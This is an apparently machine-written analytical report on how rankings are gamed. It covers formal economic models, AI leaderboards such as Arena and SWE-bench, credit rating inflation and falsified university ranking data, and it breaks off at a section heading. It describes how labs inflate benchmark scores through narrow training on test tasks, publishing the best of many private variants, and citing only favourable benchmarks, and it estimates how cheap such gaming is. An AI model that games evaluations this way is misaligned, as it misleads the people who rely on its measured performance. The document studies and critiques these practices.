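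A causal study of AI rankings could copy the existing designs. It could, for instance, compare models just either side of a boundary that readers notice, such as the one between first and second place or the last row that fits on the screen. The top two models on Arena in November 2026 were so close that chance could easily have reversed their order. If the leader's usage regularly grew faster than the runner-up's after such near-ties, with scores and prices held constant, rank would be the likely reason.

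Changes to a ranking's formula offer another natural experiment, similar to the one Luca and Smith used. When Artificial Analysis revised its index, some models could move up or down without having changed themselves. Researchers could compare usage of the models that rose and those that fell, before and after the revision. They would have to control for scores on individual tests, since a publisher may switch to business tasks just as its readers become interested in them. Customers on long contracts could serve as a comparison group, as emergency patients did in Pope's study, because a change of rank should have no immediate effect on which model they use.

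Sample size would be a serious obstacle. If a model's usage varies by about 20% from week to week for unrelated reasons, a study would need around 3,100 independent rank changes to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% effect, and about 125 to detect a 5% effect. Many changes at the top would be unusable because they happen when a new model launches, and its publicity and often its price could also shift usage. Labs also keep much of their usage data private.

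A randomised experiment would avoid most of these difficulties. A company that sells access to many labs' models could show leaderboard ranks to a random half of its visitors, hide them from the rest, and record which models people tried and which they were still paying for a month later. Krumme and colleagues' result suggests that ranks would affect which models people try more than which they keep paying for. A lab deciding how much to spend on its rank would want to know both effects.

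## Formal models of when moving a rank pays

A higher rank may bring a lab customers, but the lab gains only if raising its rank costs less than those customers are worth. Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of this trade-off. Researchers can use them to find when gaming a ranking is profitable and how much it misleads readers, but the results depend on assumptions about readers, costs and reputation.

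### Stakes and gaming ability

Suppose a lab's score is the quality of its AI model plus however many points the lab adds by gaming. Each point is worth s to the lab, where s stands for the stakes. Adding b points costs b²/(2g), so each point costs more than the one before. A lab with a high g can game cheaply, perhaps because it is skilled at it or has few scruples, and economists call g its gaming ability. The lab keeps adding points until the next one costs as much as it is worth. That happens when b/g = s, which gives

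score = quality + s × g

The ranking goes wrong because labs differ in their ability to game it and outsiders can't see those differences. A high score may then come from a good model or from a lab that is good at gaming. If all labs were equally good at gaming, they would all add the same number of points and the ranking would still be correct.

Suppose that across labs quality has a variance of 1, gaming ability has a variance of 0.25, and the two are unrelated. Multiplying ability by s multiplies its variance by s², so quality's share of the variance in scores is

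1 / (1 + 0.25s²)

| Stakes | Quality's share of score variance | Chance that the better of two labs scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 65% |

The last column assumes that quality and ability both follow a bell curve. Even at the highest stakes, the ranking puts two randomly chosen labs in the right order about two times in three, which is better than guessing but a poor basis for picking a winner.

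This is a simple case of the model in *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019). Its general result is that when stakes rise or gaming gets easier, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about the quality observers care about. New observers can therefore make a measure less useful to those who already relied on it. If investors start following a leaderboard that only researchers used to read, labs have more to gain from a high score, and the researchers learn less from it.

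The shares in the table assume that readers take scores at face value. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, also consider readers who know about the gaming and give scores less weight. Suppose readers raise their estimate of a lab's quality by w points for each extra point of score. Each point is then worth less to the lab, which adds only s × w × g. The weight that fits the resulting scores best solves

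w = 1 / (1 + 0.25s²w²)

w is about 0.85, 0.68 and 0.50 for stakes of 1, 2 and 4. In this example w also equals quality's share of the variance, so at the highest stakes well-informed readers raise that share from 0.2 to 0.5.

Labs keep gaming rankings even when readers, on average, correct for it. Suppose the average lab adds two points to its score by gaming, and readers subtract two from every score. The average lab's reputation is the same as if no lab had gamed, but it has spent resources on gaming. If it stopped, readers would not know and would still subtract two points, so it would look worse than it is. This effect, which economists call signal jamming, gives even labs that dislike gaming a reason to do it.

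Readers could judge quality more accurately if they committed in advance to react even less. In the example with stakes of 4, the best weight to commit to is about 0.42. Labs would then game less, and quality's share would rise from 0.50 to 0.59, but readers' average squared error would fall only from 0.50 to 0.46. The commitment is also hard to keep, since anyone looking at the less distorted scores would want to give them more weight. Frankel and Kartik note that in a competitive market, a bank that deliberately underused credit data would be at a disadvantage. Thousands of separate AI customers could hardly make such a commitment, though a government buying for many offices might.

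The results depend heavily on two assumptions, one of which is that quality and gaming ability are unrelated. If better labs are also better at gaming, with a correlation of 0.5, scores taken at face value explain 57% of the variation in quality at stakes of 4, instead of 20%. If weaker labs are better at gaming, with a correlation of −0.5, the scores contain no information about quality. Either is plausible, since rich labs can afford to spend more on both quality and gaming, but labs that are behind have more reason to practise gaming.

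The other assumption, which Frankel and Kartik make explicitly, is that gaming produces nothing of value. In practice, some of the work labs do to raise a score also improves their models, so higher stakes would bring some real improvement along with the distortion.

### Publishing the best of several results

A lab can raise its score without extra training by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Even if each score is measured fairly, the highest of several is likely to have been raised by chance.

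Suppose a lab enters 10 equally good versions whose scores differ only by chance, following a bell curve. On average, the highest score will be 1.54 standard deviations above the versions' true quality. The figure is 0.56 for two versions and about 2.5 for 100, so the first few entries bring most of the benefit. Singh and colleagues attribute 27 private variants to Meta before one release. Under the same assumptions, the highest of 27 scores would be about 2.0 standard deviations too high on average.

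On Arena, a score based on 1,000 votes has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The top scorer among 10 equally good versions would therefore be rated about 17 points too high, close to the 20 points that separated first place from fifth in November 2026. This advantage disappears, on average, if the publisher discards the test votes and scores the chosen version again on new ones.

In practice, versions differ in quality, and choosing among them is ordinary product development. Suppose their true scores also have a standard deviation of 11 points. The top-scoring of 10 versions would then appear about 24 points better than the average version, with 12 points due to luck and 12 to a real difference. New votes would remove the luck, but the lab would keep the other 12 points, which measure only how well the version suits Arena's voters. A lab that could test just one version would miss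 that gain too.

Luck also inflates the top score when every lab enters a single model, because the model in first place is more likely than the others to have been lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate its size on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly draw a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, rank the models again on those tasks, and measure how far the winner's score in the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then scale the excess down, because the smaller sample is noisier than the full benchmark.

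SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks, tests AI systems on 500 software engineering tasks. In the February 2026 results, two of the 173 entries shared first place with 79.2%, and the correction lowers both to 78.3%. That 0.9-point difference is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. In the random samples, the two leaders came first about 30% and 29% of the time, and the third-placed entry 26%. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a top group whose order the benchmark cannot reliably determine. With a stricter standard of evidence, the group grows to 29.

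The correction is much smaller than it would be for independent entries, because all the entries attempt the same tasks and an easy set raises all their scores together. A score near 79% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the best of 13 equal entries would be about three points too high if their luck were independent. The 10 versions in the Arena example could likewise gain less than 17 points if their luck were related.

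Across the 14 benchmarks, the corrections to the first-place score range from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. The largest is for a LiveBench instruction-following test with only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation requires about four times as many tasks, and keeping the tasks secret does not reduce it.

Xu and colleagues tested their method by choosing a winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it again on the other half. Correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73, so the method works fairly well for luck in the choice of tasks. It does not correct for unpublished results, because it uses only the entries in the table. If a lab tested 20 versions and submitted one, the extra luck would remain in its score.

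### When AI labs compete for rank

In the model of stakes and gaming ability, every extra point of score is worth something, but on a leaderboard a point may be worth nothing unless it moves an AI model past a rival. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies this kind of reward. In its formal model, a benchmark's designer first sets the rules, and the labs then simultaneously choose how much to train their models for that benchmark. Each lab pays for its training and receives a reward that depends on its rank.

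Chen and colleagues prove that any Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no lab could do better by changing only its own choice, ranks the models by true quality. They assume that stronger models keep their advantage as training continues. If a weaker model were ahead, the lab with the stronger one could therefore retake the place for no more than the weaker lab had spent to hold it. If ties go to the stronger model, the only possible equilibrium is one in which no lab trains for the benchmark.

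That equilibrium exists only if overtaking the next model always costs at least as much as the higher rank is worth. Suppose first place is worth $10 million more than second, and the lab in second place can overtake for $2 million. It will do so, and the leader will then spend a little more to retake first place. They can continue until one of them gives up. The other would then save money by cutting back, which makes overtaking cheap again. Chen and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks generally have no equilibrium. That conclusion depends on actual costs and rewards as well as on a theorem, and it does not hold for a benchmark on which overtaking is expensive enough.

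We can also use their result to work out where to expect gaming. If only the leader benefits, labs close to first place have the most incentive to game the ranking. If being in the top 50 matters, as Bowman and Bastedo found for colleges, those just below the cut-off have the most incentive. If rewards fall gradually from one rank to the next, each lab has less reason to overtake another.

Chen and colleagues provide evidence on the cost of gaming a benchmark. They trained five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and treated size as a measure of true quality. Their fitted curves imply that 18 training steps of eight examples each could be enough to change the ranking. If most benchmarks are like this one, gaming them costs almost nothing compared with developing a better model.

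One proposed remedy is tune-before-test, in which the evaluator gives every model the same training on the benchmark's type of task before testing it. Training has diminishing returns, so a model that has already been prepared gains little from further training, and a lab needs much more of it to overtake a rival. After 3,000 steps of shared training, the estimated number of extra steps needed to change the ranking rises from 18 to 384,668.

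The direction of that change is credible, but the exact number is not, because it comes from curves fitted to 3,000 steps for one family of models and extrapolated more than a hundred times beyond the data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method uses computing resources and may measure both how good a model already was and how well it adapts to a task. Labs with private models would also have to let the evaluator train those models. It is not obvious how to apply the method to Arena, where users can ask anything.

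Chen and colleagues also assume that labs know the quality of each other's models, choose their training once, and face no uncertainty about scores. If scores were noisy, a little extra training would improve a lab's chance of overtaking a rival without guaranteeing it, and competition might reach an equilibrium in which every lab does some gaming. The theorems cover only equilibria in which each lab chooses a definite amount of training. Similar contests often have equilibria in which competitors vary their effort unpredictably and the better one does not always win.

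A different remedy is to hide from labs which tasks will be on the test. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, a lab has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator instead draws tasks at random from a private set, the lab has to prepare for everything it thinks might come up, possibly including tasks the evaluator doesn't know about.

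This works only while the lab remains uncertain about what the evaluator will ask. Each round of testing reveals more, and Truong and colleagues show that the possible harm from narrow training grows with the number of tasks revealed. Using fewer tasks per round reveals them more slowly but makes scores noisier, which worsens the winner's curse. They propose that the evaluator keep looking for important tasks that the test has missed. They also make the optimistic assumption that labs already have a good idea of what society needs.

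Labs can also compete by building better models, which can make their models more alike. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, models can converge when labs are equally efficient at improving each skill, whereas labs with different advantages may specialise. In one example with two labs and two skills, each lab is four times as productive as its rival at one skill and invests only in that skill.

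The paper compares this theory with Arena data from March 2024 to September 2026. Developers improved more in the categories where they were further behind, and a 10-point larger gap predicted 4.8 points more improvement. But 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. Cohere, for example, remained relatively strong in creative writing. There is therefore little evidence that Arena has made models uniform, although specialisation declined later in the period. The data can't show what Arena contributed to either trend, because labs also respond to customers and copy each other's methods.

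Overall scores converged between July 2024 and September 2026, with the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model falling by 53% and the gap to the 50th by 66%. This should make gaming more attractive, because a smaller score gain is enough to overtake a closer rival. Some of the convergence could also come from gaming, a possibility the paper's model leaves out.

### Rating shopping and dishonest raters

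Selective disclosure has a longer history in credit ratings. The bank or company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. The issuer can also get ratings from several agencies and pay to publish only the most favourable, which is called rating shopping. Economists took a new interest in both practices after many securities with top ratings collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

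Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in 2009 that shopping can inflate published ratings even when every agency is honest. If an issuer gets two independent ratings and publishes the higher one, that rating will be 0.56 standard deviations too high on average, as with two versions of an AI model. The inflation is larger for complex products because agencies disagree more about them.

Ratings shopping works only if investors take ratings at face value. Investors who know how many ratings the issuer obtained can correct for the selection, and even those who don't can be suspicious when one is missing. AI labs can shop in the same way, without paying any rater, by citing only the benchmarks on which their models do well. Because benchmarks measure different skills, their results differ more than two agencies' ratings of the same bond, which gives labs more room to choose. Only readers who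 know the standard benchmarks can notice when an announcement leaves one out.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models rating agencies that can lie. An agency privately receives an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad, and reports a rating to the issuer. The issuer pays the fee only if it publishes the rating, and it never publishes a bad one. An agency that receives a bad signal therefore earns a fee only if it lies, but it loses its future profits if the investment defaults and investors discover the lie.

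The agency lies if the fee exceeds its expected loss of reputation. Suppose its signal is right 90% of the time and bad investments default 20% of the time. If it gives a good rating after a bad signal, it has an 18% chance of being exposed. If its future profits are worth $5 million, the expected loss is $900,000, so it would lie for a fee of $1 million but not for $800,000. If a boom cuts the default rate to 10%, the expected loss falls to $450,000 and it would lie for either fee.

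Fees also depend on who is investing. Bolton and colleagues divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the agency's incentives, and trusting ones, who believe the ratings. More trusting investors make a good rating more valuable, which raises the fee an agency can charge for inflating it. The model therefore predicts the most ratings inflation in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer defaults expose the agencies.

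Bolton and colleagues find that, for a wide range of conditions, a market with two rating agencies is less efficient than a market with one. A second rating could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance to shop for a favorable one. By analogy, more AI leaderboards would help readers who compare them all, but would also give every lab a better chance of finding one that it leads.

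The model's treatment of reputation loss applies least well to AI. Bolton and colleagues mostly treat the size of the loss as fixed. They also assume that after a default investors can tell perfectly whether the agency lied, an assumption they call "somewhat extreme". An AI model has no equivalent of a default. Customers can test one within days and would notice if a leading model were plainly bad, so concern for reputation should prevent gross inflation. It is much less effective against inflation of a few points, because nobody could tell from everyday use whether a model wins 49% or 51% of comparisons. An agency can also exploit a good reputation. Bolton and colleagues describe earlier work by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, in which an agency rates accurately until investors trust it and then sells inflated ratings.

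Leaderboard publishers also have weaker reasons to lie than the agencies in the credit model. Arena sells evaluations to labs it ranks, but labs do not have to pay to appear in its public table. The model would apply more closely if labs could withhold poor results, or if they moved their business to another publisher after a low rank.

Bolton and colleagues propose a remedy for each practice. Charging issuers before the agency produces a rating removes the reward for inflating it, since the agency earns the same fee either way. Issuers could still shop for ratings, so regulators would also have to require publication of every rating an issuer requests. A leaderboard could similarly publish the score of every version a lab tests. An agency paid in advance has less reason to do careful work, so Bolton and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to oversee its methods too.

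## Studies of gaming in university rankings

Formal models predict gaming wherever a higher rank is valuable and easy to get. University rankings provide a long record for checking this. *U.S. News* has ranked American colleges since 1983. A better rank brings a college more applicants, and colleges supply many of the figures used to rank them.

### How *U.S. News* computes a rank

*U.S. News* scores each college on a list of measures, puts the scores on a common scale, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds them up. In the 2022 edition, 20% of the total came from a survey in which college presidents, provosts and admissions deans rated other institutions. The other 80% came from numbers each college collected about itself, such as graduation rates and class sizes, as Thaddeus explains in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (2022).

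Colleges must also give the federal government some of the numbers they send to *U.S. News*, and most leading universities publish others in a standard form called the Common Data Set. Outsiders can compare those with the figures in the ranking. The rest go only to *U.S. News*, so a false one is hard to spot. Readers of a lab's own benchmark scores have the same problem, but readers of Arena's rankings do not, because Arena collects its votes itself.

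### Four ways to raise a score

A college could raise its score by reducing class sizes, for example, which made up 8% of the 2022 *U.S. News* ranking. *U.S. News* sorted classes into five size bands and gave more credit for smaller classes, with the most for those under 20 students.

A college could make a real improvement by hiring more teachers and splitting its large classes. This costs a lot, but students benefit even if the college's rank stays the same.

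A college could also reallocate effort towards whatever the ranking measures. Suppose a college has ten classes of 22 students and one lecture of 100. If it moves three students from each small class into the lecture, the share of classes with fewer than 20 students rises from zero to 91%, but the average student's class grows from 46 people to 64. Catherine Watt, an administrator at Clemson University, told a conference in 2009 that Clemson had done something similar, trimming classes of 20 to 25 students and letting larger ones grow.

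Reclassification changes only how the college counts its classes. For example, the college might list a lecture's discussion groups as separate small classes. The Common Data Set's rules forbid that, but other definitions are loose enough to allow a choice. The last option is falsification, in which the college reports a number it knows is wrong.

AI labs have the same four options as universities. A lab can build a better model, focus its training on the skills tested, choose test settings that favor its model, or report a score its model did not get.

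### What law schools did

*Engines of Anxiety*, by Espeland and Sauder, draws on more than 200 in-depth interviews with law students, university deans and other administrators. Law schools are a good subject because *U.S. News* puts them all on one list but divides colleges into several categories.

In an earlier article, *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the two sociologists describe the self-fulfilling prophecy as one of two mechanisms by which rankings change schools. If the school in 30th place loses strong applicants to the school in 25th, its next class has lower test scores, and a difference that may have been noise becomes real. Admissions data from 1996 to 2003 support this for some law schools. Reputation surveys can have the same effect, because people who barely know a school may rate it by its last rank. When Alma College surveyed 158 colleges in 1996 about the undergraduate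 reputation survey, 84% of respondents said they were unfamiliar with some of the institutions they had to rate.

The other mechanism is commensuration, which means measuring different qualities on a single scale. A school that trains lawyers for small towns and one that trains them for Wall Street have different aims, but a single list places one below the other. Deans, trustees and applicants then ask why, and the school comes under pressure to become more like those above it.

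The interviews describe what schools did under this pressure:

- **Admissions.** Schools gave more weight to the LSAT, the standard entrance test, because the ranking used their students' median score. Some steered weaker applicants into part-time programmes, whose students' scores did not count until *U.S. News* changed the rule in 2009.
- **Spending.** Schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high scores. They also paid for glossy brochures aimed at the people who filled in the reputation survey.
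- **Job placement.** Careers staff spent more time tracing graduates to record whether they had jobs, and less time advising students. Some schools counted any paid work as employment, and some gave their own graduates temporary jobs.

Moving weaker students to a part-time programme is mostly reclassification, unlike moving scholarship money, which is reallocation. The University of Illinois law school is an even clearer example of reclassification. *The New York Times* reported in 2005 that the school had valued its students' access to legal databases at $8.78 million, about 80 times what it paid, which raised its apparent spending per student.

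Interviews are good evidence of motive but weaker evidence of how much rankings changed what schools did, since a dean may use *U.S. News* as an excuse for an unpopular decision. People are also more willing to describe their rivals' tricks than their own.

### Consulting contracts and paid affiliations

QS, which publishes the QS World University Rankings, also sells advertising and consulting to universities it ranks. This is a conflict of interest like that of a credit rating agency paid by the borrowers it rates. Igor Chirikov, a researcher at Berkeley, looked for its effects in Russia, where universities must publish their large contracts. Inside Higher Ed reported that 22 of the 28 Russian universities in the main QS ranking had spent about $2.9 million on QS-related services over eight years.

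Chirikov compared universities that had at least five such contracts with those that had fewer. Between 2016 and 2021, the frequent clients rose by an average of 191 places and the others by 74. The frequent clients might have been improving faster anyway, so Chirikov also looked at the Times Higher Education ranking, which uses similar measures and whose publisher had few contracts in Russia. In that ranking, the two groups' progress did not differ significantly. With that ranking as the baseline, frequent contracts were associated with an extra rise of about 140 places. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 15 to 265 places.

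A likely source of the difference is the faculty-student ratio, which universities report themselves and which made up 20% of the QS score. Frequent clients improved by 14 points on this measure while the others did not improve, but data that the universities gave the Russian government showed no such gap. Chirikov suggests that QS staff may have unintentionally favoured good customers by accepting doubtful figures from them more readily. The estimates for this measure narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance.

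QS told Inside Higher Ed that its consulting contracts state the work has no direct relation to a university's place in any ranking. In The PIE News' *Study finds link between uni rankings and QS contracts* (2021), QS's marketing chief said the rankings team was "functionally independent". These rules are sensible, but they don't explain the 140 places.

Favouritism is only one possible explanation. Consultants may have taught clients how to present their data to QS, or the universities most determined to rise in the QS ranking may have both bought its services and worked to raise their scores on its measures. Chirikov argues that any hidden difference between the groups should have shown up in the Times Higher Education ranking too. This is a good argument against the explanation that some universities inflate their figures for every ranking, but it doesn't rule out a strategy aimed only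 at QS. Whatever the explanation, contracts were associated with higher ranks without matching evidence that the universities were better.

Researchers could repeat Chirikov's test on Arena if it published a full list of the labs that buy its services. They would compare those labs' progress on Arena with their progress on a leaderboard that doesn't sell them anything.

Universities have also paid researchers who count toward a ranking. The Shanghai ranking bases a fifth of its score on how many highly cited researchers a university has. In 2011 *Science* reported that King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia was offering such researchers about $72,000 a year. In return, they would spend a week or two on campus and add the university as a second affiliation on the official list of highly cited researchers.

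The Shanghai ranking later stopped counting second affiliations. In 2023 the consultancy SIRIS Academic reported that an unusual number of highly cited researchers were naming a Saudi university as their main affiliation while also holding posts elsewhere. Universities seem to have responded to the new rule mostly by paying for main affiliations instead of second ones. Some of these arrangements may have produced real collaboration, but a researcher who visits for only a week contributes much more to the university's ranking than to its work.

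### Columbia's figures

Columbia University rose in the *U.S. News* ranking from 18th place in 1988 to second in the 2022 edition. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, compared the figures Columbia had given *U.S. News* with other data, most of it from the university.

| Measure | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Classes with fewer than 20 students | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% |
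| Classes with 50 or more students | 8.9% | 10.6% to 12.4% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 100% | 96% at most |
| Faculty who work full time | 96.5% | 74.1% |
| Students per faculty member | 6 | 8 to 11 |

Thaddeus checked the class sizes with a spreadsheet built from Columbia's online course directory. Graduate-level classes should count only if they include undergraduates, but the directory did not show which ones did. Thaddeus therefore calculated the percentages twice, once with all the doubtful classes and once with none. The two results are close because there were only 939 doubtful classes, compared with 3,798 lower-level classes. The figure for full-time faculty was easier to check. Columbia had told *U.S. News* that it had 173 part-time faculty outside medicine, and had told the government that it had 1,662.

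In his executive summary, Thaddeus also questions Columbia's claim to the government that it spent $3.1 billion a year on instruction, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. Much of that money appears to have gone on patient care at its medical centre, which would mean Columbia reclassified a large amount of patient care spending as instruction. Columbia's graduation rates seem to have been accurate, but they left out transfer students, about 30% of new undergraduates, because *U.S. News* did not count them.

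The errors on all four measures in the table (class size, degrees, full-time status and student-faculty ratio) favoured Columbia. Four unrelated mistakes would all do so about one time in 16, so chance is a poor explanation. Deliberate fraud could explain the pattern, but so could staff checking unflattering numbers carefully and accepting flattering ones. The errors that remained would then favour the university even if nobody intended to deceive.

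In June 2022 Columbia's provost, Mary Boyce, announced that Columbia would not submit data that year while it reviewed its process. In September she conceded that it had relied on "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class size and faculty degrees (I Love the Upper West Side, 2022). *U.S. News* then ranked Columbia 18th. Because *U.S. News* had to fill in some of the missing data by its own methods, the drop does not show how much the false figures had raised Columbia's rank. Thaddeus told Gothamist that it would be ridiculous to conclude that Columbia really was the 18th best university (reprinted in Fortune, 2022).

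Former students sued, saying the false data had enticed them to enrol and allowed Columbia to overcharge them. In June 2025 Columbia agreed to a $9 million settlement covering about 22,000 of them, Stempel reported for Reuters. The settlement needed a judge's approval and did not require Columbia to admit wrongdoing. If every student claimed, each would get about $273 after legal fees, according to the *New York Times* account on TaxProf Blog (2025). That is well under 1% of a year's tuition, so the payment alone is a weak deterrent.

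### Proven fraud and disputed cases

The Columbia records leave intent uncertain, but a criminal trial established it at Temple University in Philadelphia. Temple's business school held first place in the *U.S. News* ranking of online MBA programmes for four years. In one submission, the school stated that all 255 new students had provided scores on the GMAT, an admissions test, when only 50 had. In November 2021 a federal jury convicted the former dean, Moshe Porat, of conspiracy and wire fraud, and a judge later sentenced him to 14 months in prison. Temple had already agreed to pay $4 million to former online MBA students and nearly $1.5 million to students in other programmes, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported.

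Falsification can also be modest. In 2012 Claremont McKenna College admitted that a senior admissions official had been inflating its SAT scores since 2005, typically by 10 to 20 points. Emory University admitted the same year that it had long reported the test scores of admitted students instead of enrolled students. Emory's numbers described real students, but the case can be classed as falsification rather than reclassification because the university's own inquiry found that staff had known the data were wrong.

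A civil trial over the University of Southern California's school of education is due to begin on 8 December 2026. More than 2,000 former online students allege that the university gave *U.S. News* false data and used the resulting rank to sell degrees, according to *USC Heads To Trial Over Claims It Faked Rankings* (Farrington, 2026). An outside review that the university commissioned found that the school had misreported data on its doctoral programmes from at least 2013 to 2021. The university denies that the misreporting harmed the students, and the jury must decide whether it cost them money.

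### How common each kind of conduct is

Reallocation is probably the most common of the four. It comes up often in the law school interviews, and some universities have been open about their aims. In 2007, Arizona State University tied its president's pay to a rise in the *U.S. News* ranking. Real improvement may also be common, but it is hard to attribute to rankings because universities have many other reasons to improve. Reclassification also appears widespread, at least among law schools, though much of it stays within the rules and so never becomes a misconduct case.

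Proven falsification is rare, but that is weak evidence of how often falsification happens. Ten proven cases among 1,700 colleges would imply a true rate of 0.6% if investigators caught every offender, and about 12% if they caught one in 20. Nobody knows the detection rate, and it surely varies between colleges. Columbia's case came to light because one of its professors had the skill and patience to count thousands of classes, and because the course directory was public. A college without such a professor or a public directory could report the same numbers and keep its rank.

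Thaddeus compared the ranking's figures for the share of faculty who work full time with figures calculated from public government data. The two agreed well for most institutions, and Columbia's gap was by far the largest in the top 100. Gross misreporting of this item therefore seems unusual among leading universities. But a college that wanted to lie would have reason to avoid misreporting a figure that the government also publishes. To better estimate how common misreporting is, auditors would need to choose colleges at random and check figures that only *U.S. News* receives.

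Even a random audit would have trouble telling dishonesty from error. Bahram Bekhradnia, president of a British higher education think tank, told The PIE News about a university official whose predecessor had reported income in United Arab Emirates dirhams instead of US dollars. That made the figure several times too high, apparently by accident.

### The case for rankings

Applicants may still be better off with rankings than without them. Few can visit dozens of colleges, and colleges' own brochures are promotional. Robert Morse, who long ran the *U.S. News* rankings, argued in 2007 that the magazine collected data under agreed definitions and posted them in tables that readers could compare. *U.S. News* also helps coordinate the Common Data Set, whose definitions Thaddeus used to check Columbia's figures. A ranking can also put useful pressure on a weak college, which may find a low graduation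 rate harder to ignore once applicants can see that its rivals do better.

Publishers can also remove measures that colleges can misreport. In 2023 *U.S. News* dropped from its college formula class size and faculty degrees, the two measures on which Columbia had admitted errors. Colleges can no longer improve their rank by misreporting these measures, but they also get no credit for making classes smaller.

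Thaddeus concludes that the ranking is beyond repair and that nobody should try to reform it, but the evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Figures that outsiders can check seem fairly reliable, while those that a college alone controls deserve much less trust. Applicants can still learn something from a large difference in rank, especially if the underlying graduation rates also differ, but very little from a difference of a few places.

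### Schools that withdrew

Yale Law School, which had ranked at the top since 1990, stopped cooperating with *U.S. News* in November 2022, and its dean called the rankings "profoundly flawed". Harvard and Berkeley quickly followed, and by 2023 about a third of the 196 law schools had withdrawn. In January 2023 the medical schools at Harvard, Stanford, Columbia, the University of Pennsylvania and Mount Sinai announced that they would leave.

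*U.S. News* kept ranking the law schools, because their accreditor makes them publish most of the necessary data. Yale did not fall in 2023. But the boycott did change the formula. *U.S. News* gave less weight to reputation and more to jobs and bar exam results, and stopped counting spending per student, which Illinois had inflated. It also began giving full credit for long-term fellowships that schools fund for their own graduates. Yale had wanted this change because such fellowships support public-interest work, but it also makes it easier for a rich school to raise its employment rate by funding more of them.

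Medical schools could disrupt their ranking more than law schools could because they publish less data. In 2024 *U.S. News* replaced the numbered list of medical schools with four broad tiers and left many of the schools that had withdrawn unranked. An AI lab is more like a law school in this respect, since anyone who can use its model can test and rank it without the lab's help.

It is unclear how many of these law and medical schools were sending data again by late 2026. Few colleges boycotted the undergraduate rankings, although Columbia did in June 2023. Those rankings kept growing, from nearly 1,500 institutions in 2023 to nearly 1,700 in the September 2026 edition, as Williams reported in *These are the top colleges, universities in the 2027 U.S. News rankings* (2026).

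## Studies of inflated credit ratings

Credit ratings are easier to test than university rankings. A credit rating forecasts whether a borrower will repay, so researchers can later check it against whether the borrower did. Critics of a university ranking can show that a college reported the wrong class sizes, but they can't show what its rank should have been, because there is no agreed way to measure which university is best.

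### How ratings work and who pays for them

Rating agencies grade debt by letter. On S&P's scale the best grade is AAA, followed by AA, A, BBB and so on down to D, for default. Plus and minus signs split most grades into smaller steps called notches. Bonds at BBB− or above count as investment grade. Moody's and Fitch, the other two large agencies, use similar scales.

Even good borrowers sometimes default, so one default doesn't prove a rating wrong. Researchers have to compare default rates across many bonds with the same grade. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) cites S&P figures showing that 0.51% of BBB debts default within three years, compared with 1.17% of BBB− debts. A study would need about 3,000 bonds in each grade to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, even if defaults were independent. In practice, defaults cluster in recessions, so inflated ratings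 can go unnoticed through years of growth.

John Moody published the first ratings of corporate securities in 1909, in a book that graded American railroad bonds. No regulation yet used the grades, and public information explained most of them, but they still affected bond prices. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that yields rose on bonds that Moody graded lower than their market prices implied.

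For decades, investors paid for credit ratings by subscription. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Under this issuer-pays model, everyone could read the ratings for free, but the agencies now depended on fees from the borrowers they rated.

### When S&P began charging issuers

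Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, which gave researchers a natural experiment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging too, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

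The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which cut the yield a borrower had to pay by roughly 0.1 percentage points. That saved the borrower $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

If bonds had become safer, Moody's ratings should have risen too. S&P's ratings also rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade, whereas a general change of method would probably have affected other bonds as well. This is good evidence that S&P's ratings changed because of who paid for them, but weaker evidence that the new ratings were wrong, since S&P might have been too strict before 1974.

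### Competition from Fitch

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied how S&P's and Moody's ratings changed as Fitch became a serious rival. The ratings rose, correlated less closely with bond yields, and became worse at predicting default. If the two agencies had only been correcting ratings that were too strict, their predictions should have improved. The result fits the model by Bolton and colleagues, in which a second agency lets issuers take their business elsewhere.

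The cause is disputed, however. Fitch's market share varied between industries, which also differ in other ways that could affect ratings. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, tried to account for these differences and found no remaining link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings. It is therefore uncertain whether competition lowered standards for ordinary corporate bonds, though the evidence is stronger for more complicated securities.

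### Securities built from pooled debt

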